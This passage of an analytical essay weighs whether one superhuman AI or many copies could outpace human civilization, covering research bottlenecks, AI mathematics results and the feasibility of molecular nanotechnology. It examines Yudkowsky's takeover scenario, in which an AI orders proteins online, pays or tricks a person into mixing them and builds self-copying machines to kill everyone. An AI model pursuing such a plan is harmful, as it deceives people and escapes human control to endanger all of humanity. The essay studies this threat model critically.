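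The proof assumes that an agent makes perfect use of what it has read. Real models lose track of details in long or cluttered material, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to catch up with a single agent when this happens. More important for research, the proof compares a message with material that one agent already holds. It doesn't apply when there is too much material for any one mind, or when several agents find things that nobody has read yet, as is usually the case in a scientific field.

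Copies of one model also lose something to their sameness when they all think about one question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure how many independent agents a team is really worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' answers, a team of *N* is worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 and a thousand are worth 5, and no number of them is ever worth more than 5.

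In their experiments with up to 30 agents, debate made this worse. Thirty debating agents gave answers about as varied as those of 1.2 independent agents on hard multiple-choice questions, and 1.8 on math problems. When thirty agents reconsidered their own answers to the math problems without seeing anyone else's, they were equivalent to about 6 independent agents. For agents working this way, ρ fell as the team grew, and the equivalent number of independent agents rose roughly as *N*^0.25, which has the same form as the economists' formula. At that rate, a thousand agents would be equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

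Bertalanič and Fortuna used mostly small models that anyone can download, so stronger ones may behave differently. Mixing models from different developers raised the ceiling, as expected if sameness is the problem. The measure counts variety among answers to one question, not work done, and thirty copies can still do thirty separate jobs.

Holding total computing fixed is the right way to test whether ten human-equivalents do better as one mind or as ten. It is less useful for predicting what a company with hundreds of thousands of instances could do, because a company with enough chips can tolerate waste. A team may also finish sooner, even when it uses more computing in total.

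### Minds made of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence is social by nature. They think the usual picture of a single giant mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social, and they expect the next one to involve many AIs and people, in institutions that allow for both cooperation and conflict.

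As part of their evidence, they cite findings that advanced AI models simulate several interacting participants, which they call "societies of thought", and that this makes the models' reasoning more accurate. They write that, in this sense, the intelligence explosion "is already here".

If a model reasons better by staging a debate with itself, then a variety of viewpoints is useful, but it doesn't follow that they have to belong to separate minds. The participants in an internal debate share everything the model has read, so they lose no information in messages to each other. This is the advantage a unified mind has according to the integrated-mind view, and it agrees with Tran and Kiela's results. The evidence about societies of thought is therefore compatible with both views.

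Evans and colleagues expect this leap in intelligence to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humanity because previous ones were. This historical argument is harder to judge because there have been only a few such leaps, and the one that produced humans also changed the brain.

The network scientist Petter Holme is not persuaded. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he argues that groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent, and gives the public debate about AI as an example of collective stupidity. He suggests that collective intelligence may have outweighed collective stupidity until recently, and that the two may now cancel out. AIs that learned from us would then face the same "wall of stupidity" that we do. Holme says nobody knows whether this or the more hopeful story is true.

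He also recommends that people stop arguing from analogies with human society, which he admits he has just done. AI systems resemble us partly because they learned from us, and their developers may soon optimize them in ways that end the resemblance. This is good advice, and it counts against both Grace's argument and Evans's, which rely on how human societies got ahead. The experiments with AI agents are small, but they don't depend on the analogy.

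### Corporations

Companies are the most familiar example of power that comes from numbers. Grace objects that the usual case for AI risk would also make corporations a threat to humanity's survival. This objection is about corporations' goals as well as their abilities. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal, and one like "maximize revenue" may be useful for a while and harmful later.

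She anticipates the reply that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, or that corporations aren't smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI must then include those conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations.

An unsigned comment below the AI Impacts survey takes a reply like Soares's, that employees don't add up to a superintelligence, and turns it into a test of whether you should trust the other side's judgment over your own. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a mistake, you should conclude that you have misunderstood the position. Nobody defers to a company that way, since companies make mistakes that outsiders can see for years, and their share price often rises as soon as they fire the chief executive responsible. Even markets, which combine the knowledge of far more people, are good only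 at certain things. They price big companies well enough that it is very hard to predict a large change in the share price from public information, but nobody knows how to pay a market to design a nuclear plant.

This reply is good if the AI is as far above us as a chess program is at chess, but much weaker for a 10x human-equivalent AI, which would presumably make mistakes that people could see, as very able people do. A second commenter added that this kind of efficiency is relative, since an institution that is hard for one person to outguess may be easy for a larger institution to outguess. So Grace's comparison is still fairly persuasive for a moderately superhuman AI, as far as thinking is concerned.

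The integrated-mind view is weaker on the question of control. A company that tried something monstrous would need its employees to keep working, and some would refuse or tell the police. A company's worth of AI copies might not include any that would. This difference doesn't depend on how well a single mind thinks, so it supports the many-copies view more.

### Which tasks favor which

| Kind of task | Example | What the evidence favors |
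|---|---|---|
| Separate pieces that someone can combine | Financial research | Numbers, clearly |
| One answer that several members could find and others could check | Shaw's easier problems | Numbers, though gains may end early |
| Estimating a quantity | Guessing a weight | Numbers, if people's errors differ |
| Steps that depend on each other | Planning in Minecraft, questions that combine several facts | One mind, at equal computing |
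| One conversation or one continuous plan | Customer service | One mind, from a single flawed test |
| A long contest with a great deal to search | Chess | One champion, narrowly, over thousands of weaker players |
| A problem beyond every member of the group | Shaw's last two problems | Not numbers, though it takes a stronger mind to do better |
| Months of research on something new | Designing a machine that nobody has built | Untested |

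The last row matters most for nanotechnology, but neither kind of experiment tested anything close to it. The studies of people used puzzles and games. The studies of AI agents used up to thirty agents on tasks a model could finish in one session, and none compared a large, well-organized team with a single AI far more capable than its members.

A long design project would probably combine several of the kinds in the table. Agents could examine thousands of candidate parts separately, and having more agents would speed this up. One mind that could keep the whole design in view would be better at making choices that affect the whole machine. There might also be a problem that none of the agents could solve. The owner of a strong AI could put copies of it on the parts and leave the overall design to one instance, much as Krush combined the work of thousands of players. But that instance would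 be responsible for the whole design, as Krush was for the 54th move, and copies of the same model might be less likely than Bacrot was to suggest something better.

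## Where thinking is the limit and where it is not

People who expect such an AI to join the economy as one more participant see humanity's failure to build molecular nanotechnology as evidence that a somewhat better mind couldn't build it soon either. Whether that follows depends on why humanity failed.

A problem may have gone unsolved because nobody had the right idea or could follow a long enough chain of reasoning. In that case a better thinker might solve it quickly. Or it may have been within people's abilities, but too few of them worked on it. Then an AI no cleverer than they were could solve it if its owner ran enough copies. Or people may have lacked facts that only experiments could supply, and the experiments were slow, expensive or impossible with the instruments they had. Only in this last case would a better thinker get stuck in much the same place as everyone else.

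In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives examples of research limited by thinking and research limited by data. In the 1980s biologists noticed unusual repeated sequences in the DNA of bacteria, now called CRISPR, which turned out to be part of a bacterial immune system. It took about another 25 years for anyone to realize that the system could be used to edit genes. Amodei thinks the discovery could have come years earlier, which suggests that biologists were short of ideas or attention. Particle physicists, by contrast, have plenty of theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps in getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

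Past failure to solve a problem doesn't show whether thinking is the limit, because either way the problem stays open for decades and specialists call it hard.

### How much faster thinking speeds up research

Suppose people on a project spend a share *p* of their time thinking and the rest waiting for experiments, instruments and deliveries. If an AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast and changes nothing else, the project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. The whole project therefore speeds up by a factor of

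1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. For *s* = 10 and a project that would otherwise take ten years, it gives:

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up when thinking is 10 times as fast | Length of the ten-year project | Speed-up if thinking took no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
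| 50% | 1.8 | 5.5 years | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 1.9 years | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 1.1 years | 100 |

In the middle row, once thinking is ten times as fast, waiting takes up more than half of the remaining time. Making thinking ten times faster again would less than double the project's speed.

When *s* is 10, no project can go more than ten times as fast, whatever the value of *p*, so decades of work can't be done in days.

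It is also easy to use the wrong value for *s*, which measures how much faster the whole project's thinking goes, not how much faster the AI thinks than one person. If an AI worth ten people joins a field of twenty, *s* is 1.5, and with *p* at 90 percent the field speeds up by a factor of 1.4. If the AI joins a field of 7,000, the speedup is too small to notice. Multiplying that field's thinking by ten would take about 6,300 such AIs, which is why the many-copies view requires thousands of copies.

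The formula is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes the experiments are fixed. A better thinker might choose better experiments, learn more from each one and skip those whose results it could predict. If it needed only a fifth as many, a project that was half thinking would go 6.7 times as fast instead of 1.8 times. Much of the disagreement about what a superhuman AI could do quickly is about how many experiments thinking can replace.

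### A message from the stars

The best-known argument that thinking can replace nearly all experiments is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It is set in a world like ours, except that the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars start to flicker. Every second or so, one star becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, so people read the changes as a string of bits. The flickering stops after about six weeks and 4,194,304 bits.

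Mathematicians and physicists spend ten years on the string. They work out that it forms a grid, and their two leading theories are that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it shows the state of a simple computation. Then a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory and not the other. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of what amounts to a video.

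In the story, our universe turns out to be a simulation inside that other one, run by beings who are slow and not very bright. Humanity eventually learns to talk to them, gets onto their internet, reads some of their physics papers and pays someone to mix the contents of some vials that arrive in the mail. The vials contain the equivalent of proteins, which assemble themselves into nanomachines. All this takes three days for the beings outside. Humanity stands for a superintelligent AI, and the beings outside stand for us.

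Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information available to him. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a possible explanation by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

Yudkowsky agrees with the objection that a limited amount of data can support only a limited number of conclusions, but he thinks the limit is much higher than the people who raise it imagine. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty perfectly informative bits could therefore narrow a million equally likely theories down to one, and even a short video has many millions of bits. Most of them are redundant, since each frame looks much like the last, but a video could still support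 many more conclusions than people draw from it.

The history of general relativity partly supports him. By the middle of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the difference more than fifty years later, so what had been missing was an idea. But the measurement came from long, careful observation with telescopes, and a webcam pointed at an apple could not have replaced it.

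Near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by roughly one part in a billion. A webcam with a thousand rows of pixels shows the apple's position to about one part in a thousand, so the footage is about a million times too coarse to tell the theories apart. The AI would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity, and Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down. The blogger titotal tested the apple passage in an essay. Yudkowsky's claim survives this objection because he says only that the AI would consider general relativity, but that makes the claim weaker than it first appears. Someone who wants to build a machine needs to know which theory is true, and if the existing data fit several, they can find out only by collecting new data.

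Defenders can reply that a complete explanation of the video has to reproduce every pixel, and that few short programs would do so. But finding those programs means searching an enormous number of candidates. Solomonoff induction, the theoretical ideal that Yudkowsky refers to, considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to the simpler ones, which takes infinite computing power. He uses it to show how high the limit is and doesn't claim that any real machine could reach it, let alone one ten times as capable as a person.

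Some processes are also hard to predict however good the theory is. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely extends the forecast by 3.3 days, and a million times as precisely by only 20 days. This limits inventors less than forecasters, because an inventor can often choose a design that behaves predictably, as clockmakers do. It is a bigger problem when the machine has to work in surroundings its designer didn't choose.

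The story also gives its humans much more than a tenfold advantage. Half a billion years pass for them in three days outside, so they live about 60 billion times as fast as the beings they outwit. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person would have a month of thinking in those three days. Even with their advantage, the humans still rely on other people's experiments. They read the other universe's physics papers and learn more from them than the physicists who wrote them did.

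The strongest part of the argument is therefore that existing data contain more than people have noticed, as CRISPR and Mercury's orbit both suggest. We can't tell from the story how much more they contain, or whether that includes what an inventor would need.

### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei's essay is about the benefits of AI, not takeover, but it is a useful counterpoint because he assumes an AI far stronger than one ten times as capable as a person. He imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how fast it could transform a field.

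He rejects the idea that it would solve everything in seconds or days, and also the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one more worker or machine. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots. Amodei thinks we should ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that can be in short supply when intelligence isn't:

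- Speed of the outside world. Cells, animals, hardware and people all take time to respond, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.
- Data. As in particle physics, sometimes nobody has the facts that would decide the question.
- Predictability. Some systems are chaotic or too tangled for anyone to predict much better than we already do.
- Permission. Laws, clinical trials, habits and the need to avoid harming people slow down many projects.
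- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, for instance, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

An AI that wants to overpower people has no reason to respect laws or clinical trials, and Amodei says his point about permission assumes an AI that shares our values. The other four limits would apply to a hostile AI as much as to a friendly one.

He thinks most of these limits would hold AI back at first, but that it would gradually find ways around them. For example, it could invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, or help build the instruments that collect the missing data. That makes his list harder to use as an argument against a fast takeover, because nobody can rule out a way around a particular limit, although testing a new method would take time.

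He guesses that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks a country of geniuses could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. People could often have made them years earlier, and many came from small projects that others had overlooked. Most don't depend on each other, so researchers could pursue many at once. He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

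In the formula above, this means practically instant thinking and a share of about a tenth for everything else. He is "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many things, including animal experiments and the design of new instruments, would have to work the first time. Oddly, he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about the same rate. He seems to mean that experiments cause a delay at the start, after which much can happen in parallel.

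He says these are guesses. As the head of an AI company, he has reasons to make his product sound powerful, which makes his caution about the first year more persuasive. If millions of geniuses would need years to transform biology, one AI worth ten people is very unlikely to do anything comparable in weeks. The estimate is much weaker evidence about fields where experiments are quick or where there are none.

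### Mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, so *p* is close to 1. People and AIs can also write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An AI can therefore try thousands of arguments using only computing time, and only the valid ones pass. If a better thinker can succeed where people have failed, the effect should appear first in mathematics, and it did in the autumn of 2026.

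Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the most careful test, from September. Thomas Bloom has cataloged 1,217 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 652 were still open. Bloom chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch gave five leading models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean.

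GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, solved two of them. It disproved one statement in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts with bigger budgets and different setups, and the total rose to five after more than $220,000 of computing.

Astra solved the first two problems in all ten of its attempts, and the other three in a third to a half of its attempts. Epoch made 172 attempts on the remaining 63 problems, mostly two to five per problem, and all of them failed. A model that solves a problem one time in three can easily fail two to five times in a row, so Astra might have solved some of the 63 with more attempts. Still, the results look more as if Astra either can or can't solve a given problem than as if it would succeed with enough attempts.

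A better model solved more of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks them, people and AIs together had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29. Many of the solutions came at once, when OpenAI released more than 700 proofs from a model it had not made public. OpenAI may have spent far more per problem than Epoch did, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model's quality.

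Even 17 out of 68 leaves most of the list unsolved. This helps correct the impression left by the famous successes, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and say little about the ones they fail on.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and until 2026 only one had been solved. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

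On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. About 10,000 agents had found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched its first agents. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Epoch's count of digital workers equated a person's working day with 240,000 tokens. At that rate, the agents' output equals roughly 2,200 years of one person's thinking, or eleven years' work for a field of 200. The conversion is crude, since a token of an AI's output may be worth much less than a token of a mathematician's thought. But it suggests that the agents outdid the field partly by thinking more, which fits the many-copies view.

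The agents also had a good deal of human help, similar to what Irina Krush gave the World team against Kasparov. OpenAI's researchers chose the problem after hearing a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, which was a valuable hint that a solution was within reach. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that the equations never break down and others to look for a breakdown. About 100 agents then solved a simpler version of the problem, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers moved agents over from other problems, showed them the solution, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups.

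The agents probably solved Navier–Stokes only months or a few years before mathematicians, who were by then using AI themselves, would have. Scientific American reported that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used AI to show on August 15 that a version of the Euler equations breaks down. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed that Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved.

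Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, but its 166 pages are very hard to follow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found in October that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't match its written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Nobody outside their team has checked it yet, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

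#### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

In late October, OpenAI announced another result, about the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. The first half of this Millennium problem, Yang–Mills, asks for a proof that the theory makes sense mathematically. On November 10, a committee of five physicists said it was satisfied with the AI's proof after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right question. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, and the committee members said they don't claim to fully understand it.

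Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes a proof in which the AI built on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The article quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who saw no fundamental obstacle in Balaban's program, only great complexity, and believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the proof was delayed because too few capable people worked on it, and ten would have been enough. The second half of the problem asks for a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten thinks there is nothing like Balaban's work to build on for that half, and he guesses that a solution is far off.

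The Riemann hypothesis received plenty of attention after Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the positions of certain points where a function equals zero, and those positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge published a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code, which he had developed with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers checked that the code compiles and compared the statement it proves with the standard statement of the hypothesis, using two independent tools. They also ran the proof through several checking programs written in different languages. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found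 no errors. The Clay Institute will wait at least two years after an eligible publication before considering whether to award the prize.

Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) describes how they divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude supplied key steps, and Alpöge wrote that it "far outpaced me". He admits that he hasn't yet mastered the parts Claude worked out. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports him saying that the work produced more than 250,000 pages. Reading them at two minutes a page would take over four working years.

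This is the clearest counterexample to the inference from humanity's failure. Many of the best mathematicians had tried over 167 years, and one mathematician with an AI succeeded in six weeks. Grace treated math problems just beyond the best person's ability as an exception to her argument, but such problems now look less unusual.

It is weaker evidence that an AI could outdo civilization by itself. Alpöge set the direction, and the proof relies on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that a large community built over years. The Yang–Mills proof likewise relies on Balaban's methods. This fits the one-node view, in which progress happens when a capable newcomer adds to what others have made. But at least in mathematics, a newcomer can add more in a few weeks than that view implied.

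### Laboratories

In mathematics, checking took hours or days. Biologists often wait days or weeks for bacteria to grow or a reaction to finish, months for animal experiments and years for trials in people. Amodei expects AI to do everything a biologist does, including running laboratory robots or telling people which experiments to run. A robot laboratory that never closed would run about four times as many hours as one open 40 hours a week, but its cells would grow no faster.

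A laboratory can partly get around this by running many experiments at once. Suppose a process works at only one of a million settings, and each test takes a week and shows whether the setting tried is too high or too low. A laboratory that runs one test at a time can halve the range every week, so it needs 20 weeks. With nine tests a week, spread evenly over the range, it can cut the range to a tenth each time and finish in six weeks. With 999 tests a week, it needs only two. The search takes at least a week, however clever the experimenter is, unless theory alone can pick out the right setting.

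Theory can often replace some of the tests. If calculation could narrow the million settings to a thousand, the laboratory that runs one test a week would need 10 weeks instead of 20. Real research involves many dials, test results are noisy, and nobody knows at the start which dials matter. An AI worth ten people could plan the tests better than most laboratories do, but it would still need somebody to build and run the equipment.

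AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best example of computation replacing laboratory work. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years, and AlphaFold has replaced many of these experiments with predictions made on a computer. Amodei points out that it did much better than decades of careful physical modeling by people. But it depended on past experiments, because it learned from many thousands of shapes that people had already found in the laboratory and recorded in a consistent form.

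Testing a product takes time even if it works on the first attempt. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, far faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. An AI that didn't care about safety could skip the trials, but it would still have to find out whether its invention worked. If that took ten rounds of building and testing, each taking a week and depending on the last, the AI would need ten weeks however fast it thought.

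## Could nanotechnology be designed by thought and built quickly?

Yudkowsky's (2008) takeover scenario, from a chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, avoids most of this waiting because the AI does nearly all the work by thinking and needs people only to make and mix a few molecules. The AI learns to design proteins (the chain-like molecules that carry out most tasks in living cells) that fold into machine parts. It orders them online from companies that make molecules for customers, and pays or tricks someone into mixing them. The parts assemble into a crude machine that accepts instructions. This machine builds a better one, and after a few generations the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

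He guessed that this might take about a week once the AI could predict how proteins fold. But he was imagining an AI that thinks a million times as fast as a person, so in that week it would do what would take a person over 19,000 years of thinking.

*AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, has a shorter version, in which the final machines are "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, copy themselves using elements from the air, and spread until they can kill everybody at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since it would presumably think of something better. But it is a lower bound only if it would work, and each stage relies on an assumption.

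| Stage | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The AI designs proteins that fold into working parts | It can predict what a new protein will do, as well as its shape |
| A company makes the proteins and ships them | The supplier accepts the order and the molecules arrive intact |
| Somebody mixes them without knowing their purpose | The parts assemble without expert handling |
| The result takes instructions from the AI | The design works the first time, or the AI can find out why it failed and order again |
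| It builds stronger machines in steps | Every machine can make the next, including the first one that isn't made of protein |
| The last machines copy themselves outdoors | They can find energy and materials, and living things can't stop them |

Most of the published debate is about the fourth and fifth rows.

### Drexler's machines

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines that would hold reactive molecules in chosen positions and so build almost anything the laws of nature allow. He expected engineers to begin with designed proteins and use these to make tougher machines. Yudkowsky's scenario takes its stages from Drexler but goes through them much faster.

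Drexler worked out the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book based on his doctoral thesis. In ordinary chemistry, molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random, and the chemist chooses conditions that make the wanted reaction happen often. Drexler instead proposed mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. A stiff arm would press a reactive molecule against one spot so that it reacts only there.

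The arm has to be stiff because heat makes everything that small jitter. The typical sideways error of its tip is

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*<sub>s</sub>),

where *T* is the temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, and *k*<sub>s</sub> is the stiffness, or how much force it takes to push the tip aside by a given distance. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per meter wobbles by about 0.02 nanometers, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. If the arm is a hundred times softer, it wobbles by about 0.2 nanometers and can easily hit the wrong atom. Proteins are soft, so Drexler wanted materials more like diamond. He treated diamond itself chiefly as a test case, so difficulties with diamond tell us less about his general idea than they may seem to.

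The idea is alarming because the machines could copy themselves. *Nanosystems* estimates that such a manufacturing system could double its capacity in under 10,000 seconds, or about three hours.

If the first machine weighed as much as a bacterium, about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms, fifty doublings would produce about 10¹⁵ machines weighing about a kilogram in total. This would take less than six days, so the speed of the whole process depends almost entirely on how long it takes to get the first machine.

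### The argument with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that assemblers could never work. When an atom forms a bond, the atoms around it shift too, so Smalley thought a machine would have to control all of them at once. It would need many tiny fingers, and there isn't room for them. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and the atom they were moving would stick to them. These are known as the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

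Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold one reactive molecule by a single stiff handle and press it into place, where it would react. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells, have no fingers either. In their last exchange, which Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water and that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal that way. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water.

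Smalley first criticized something Drexler hadn't proposed, but his final question was good. Drexler could answer it only with calculations for a few reactions, because nobody had built the tools.

At the request of the US Congress, the National Research Council assessed the feasibility of this kind of manufacturing in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The council neither endorsed nor dismissed the idea. It found that researchers could do the theoretical calculations, but nobody could reliably predict which reactions would work, how often they would go wrong, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste. As a result, nobody could predict how complex the products might become. The council recommended funding people who could connect their models to experimental demonstrations.

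### What experiments have achieved

The main instrument for moving single atoms is the scanning tunneling microscope, which passes a very sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current between them. In 1990 two IBM researchers used one to spell "IBM" in xenon atoms. In 2003 another team moved single silicon atoms using mechanical force alone.

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler, wanted to go much further. Their Nanofactory Collaboration, which began in the early 2000s, planned four steps: place atoms on diamond, build complex structures that way, run many tools at once, and build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have factories on the market by 2030.

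titotal, who is a computational physicist, looked into what became of the plan in 2023. Nearly everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. The one experimental group belonged to Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, who told titotal that ten months of work on diamond had produced only a few poor images. A needle that loses its sharp tip on silicon can recover if the researcher pushes it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, and good diamond surfaces are difficult to prepare. Moriarty's group switched to silicon, where it had more success and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found very little research on the subject after 2013 and concluded that it was "fairly dead".

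It has since revived. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, published two sets of results in 2026. The first, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. The researchers moved a flat silicon chip above a surface holding many upright molecules, whereas the usual microscope has one needle above a surface. Each molecule carried two carbon atoms at its tip and also served as the needle that imaged the chip. Pressing the chip against a molecule and pulling it away left the carbon on the chip, with no voltage applied.

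A layer of hydrogen kept the carbon from bonding to most of the silicon, and the researchers removed the hydrogen only where they wanted carbon. The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They could also add a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. Later steps in the sequence succeeded between 84 and 97 percent of the time. Their largest pattern was an X made of 18 carbon atoms.

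In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was much less reliable. It left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. Either of two bonds can break when the tool pulls away, and their calculated strengths differ by only about half a percent, too little for the researchers to predict confidently which would break. They then designed a tool with a stronger bond by replacing a germanium atom with a carbon atom, and changed the legs that hold the tool upright. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

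This example shows how thought and experiment combine. The improved design came from theory and worked far better than anyone could have counted on, but the researchers learned how unreliable the old tool was by trying it about 200 times.

These results weaken the "sticky fingers" objection, at least for silicon, but nobody has made a moving part this way, let alone a machine that makes other machines. The experiments also took place in a vacuum, mostly at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where an arm jitters almost nine times less than at room temperature.

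Current methods also place far too few atoms. A bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms, and a single tool that placed one every second would need over 3,000 years to place that many. Errors also add up. If each step works 93 percent of the time, a sequence of a hundred steps will succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Unless the builder could find and repair mistakes, a structure that takes a million steps would need an error rate below one in a million per step to come out right even half the time. Blue and colleagues took a first step toward repair by removing stray silicon atoms, but a factory would have to make repairs quickly and on an enormous scale.

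Very few people work on any of this, even counting a couple of other companies. The second paper has 58 authors, including all 47 from the first. This supports the reply that hardly anyone has tried.

### Why titotal expects decades

titotal guessed in 2023 that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Part of the argument was the difficulty of letting go. A tool can only pick up atoms by bonding to them, so placing them is like laying a brick that is glued to your hand. In one of the collaboration's simulations of carbon on diamond, the tool took the atoms away with it in four out of five runs. A later and more advanced simulation had the tool succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

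CBN's success with a different tool on silicon doesn't settle which simulation was right about diamond. The same calculations also found that two tools could fuse if they touched, or that one could pull hydrogen off the other and become useless. CBN's success doesn't address this problem, because its tools stand well apart. Each also supplies its carbon only once, whereas a factory would need to reload millions of tools and keep them from touching.

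#### The cost of simulation

An AI might hope to work all this out on a computer. Quantum mechanics describes molecules extremely accurately, but the exact equations are far too big to solve. To describe *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction, a computer has to store about

*K*<sup>3*N*</sup>

numbers. titotal's example is a small piece of salt with 28 electrons. With ten grid points in each direction, this comes to 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Ten times as much memory would make room for only a third of an electron more.

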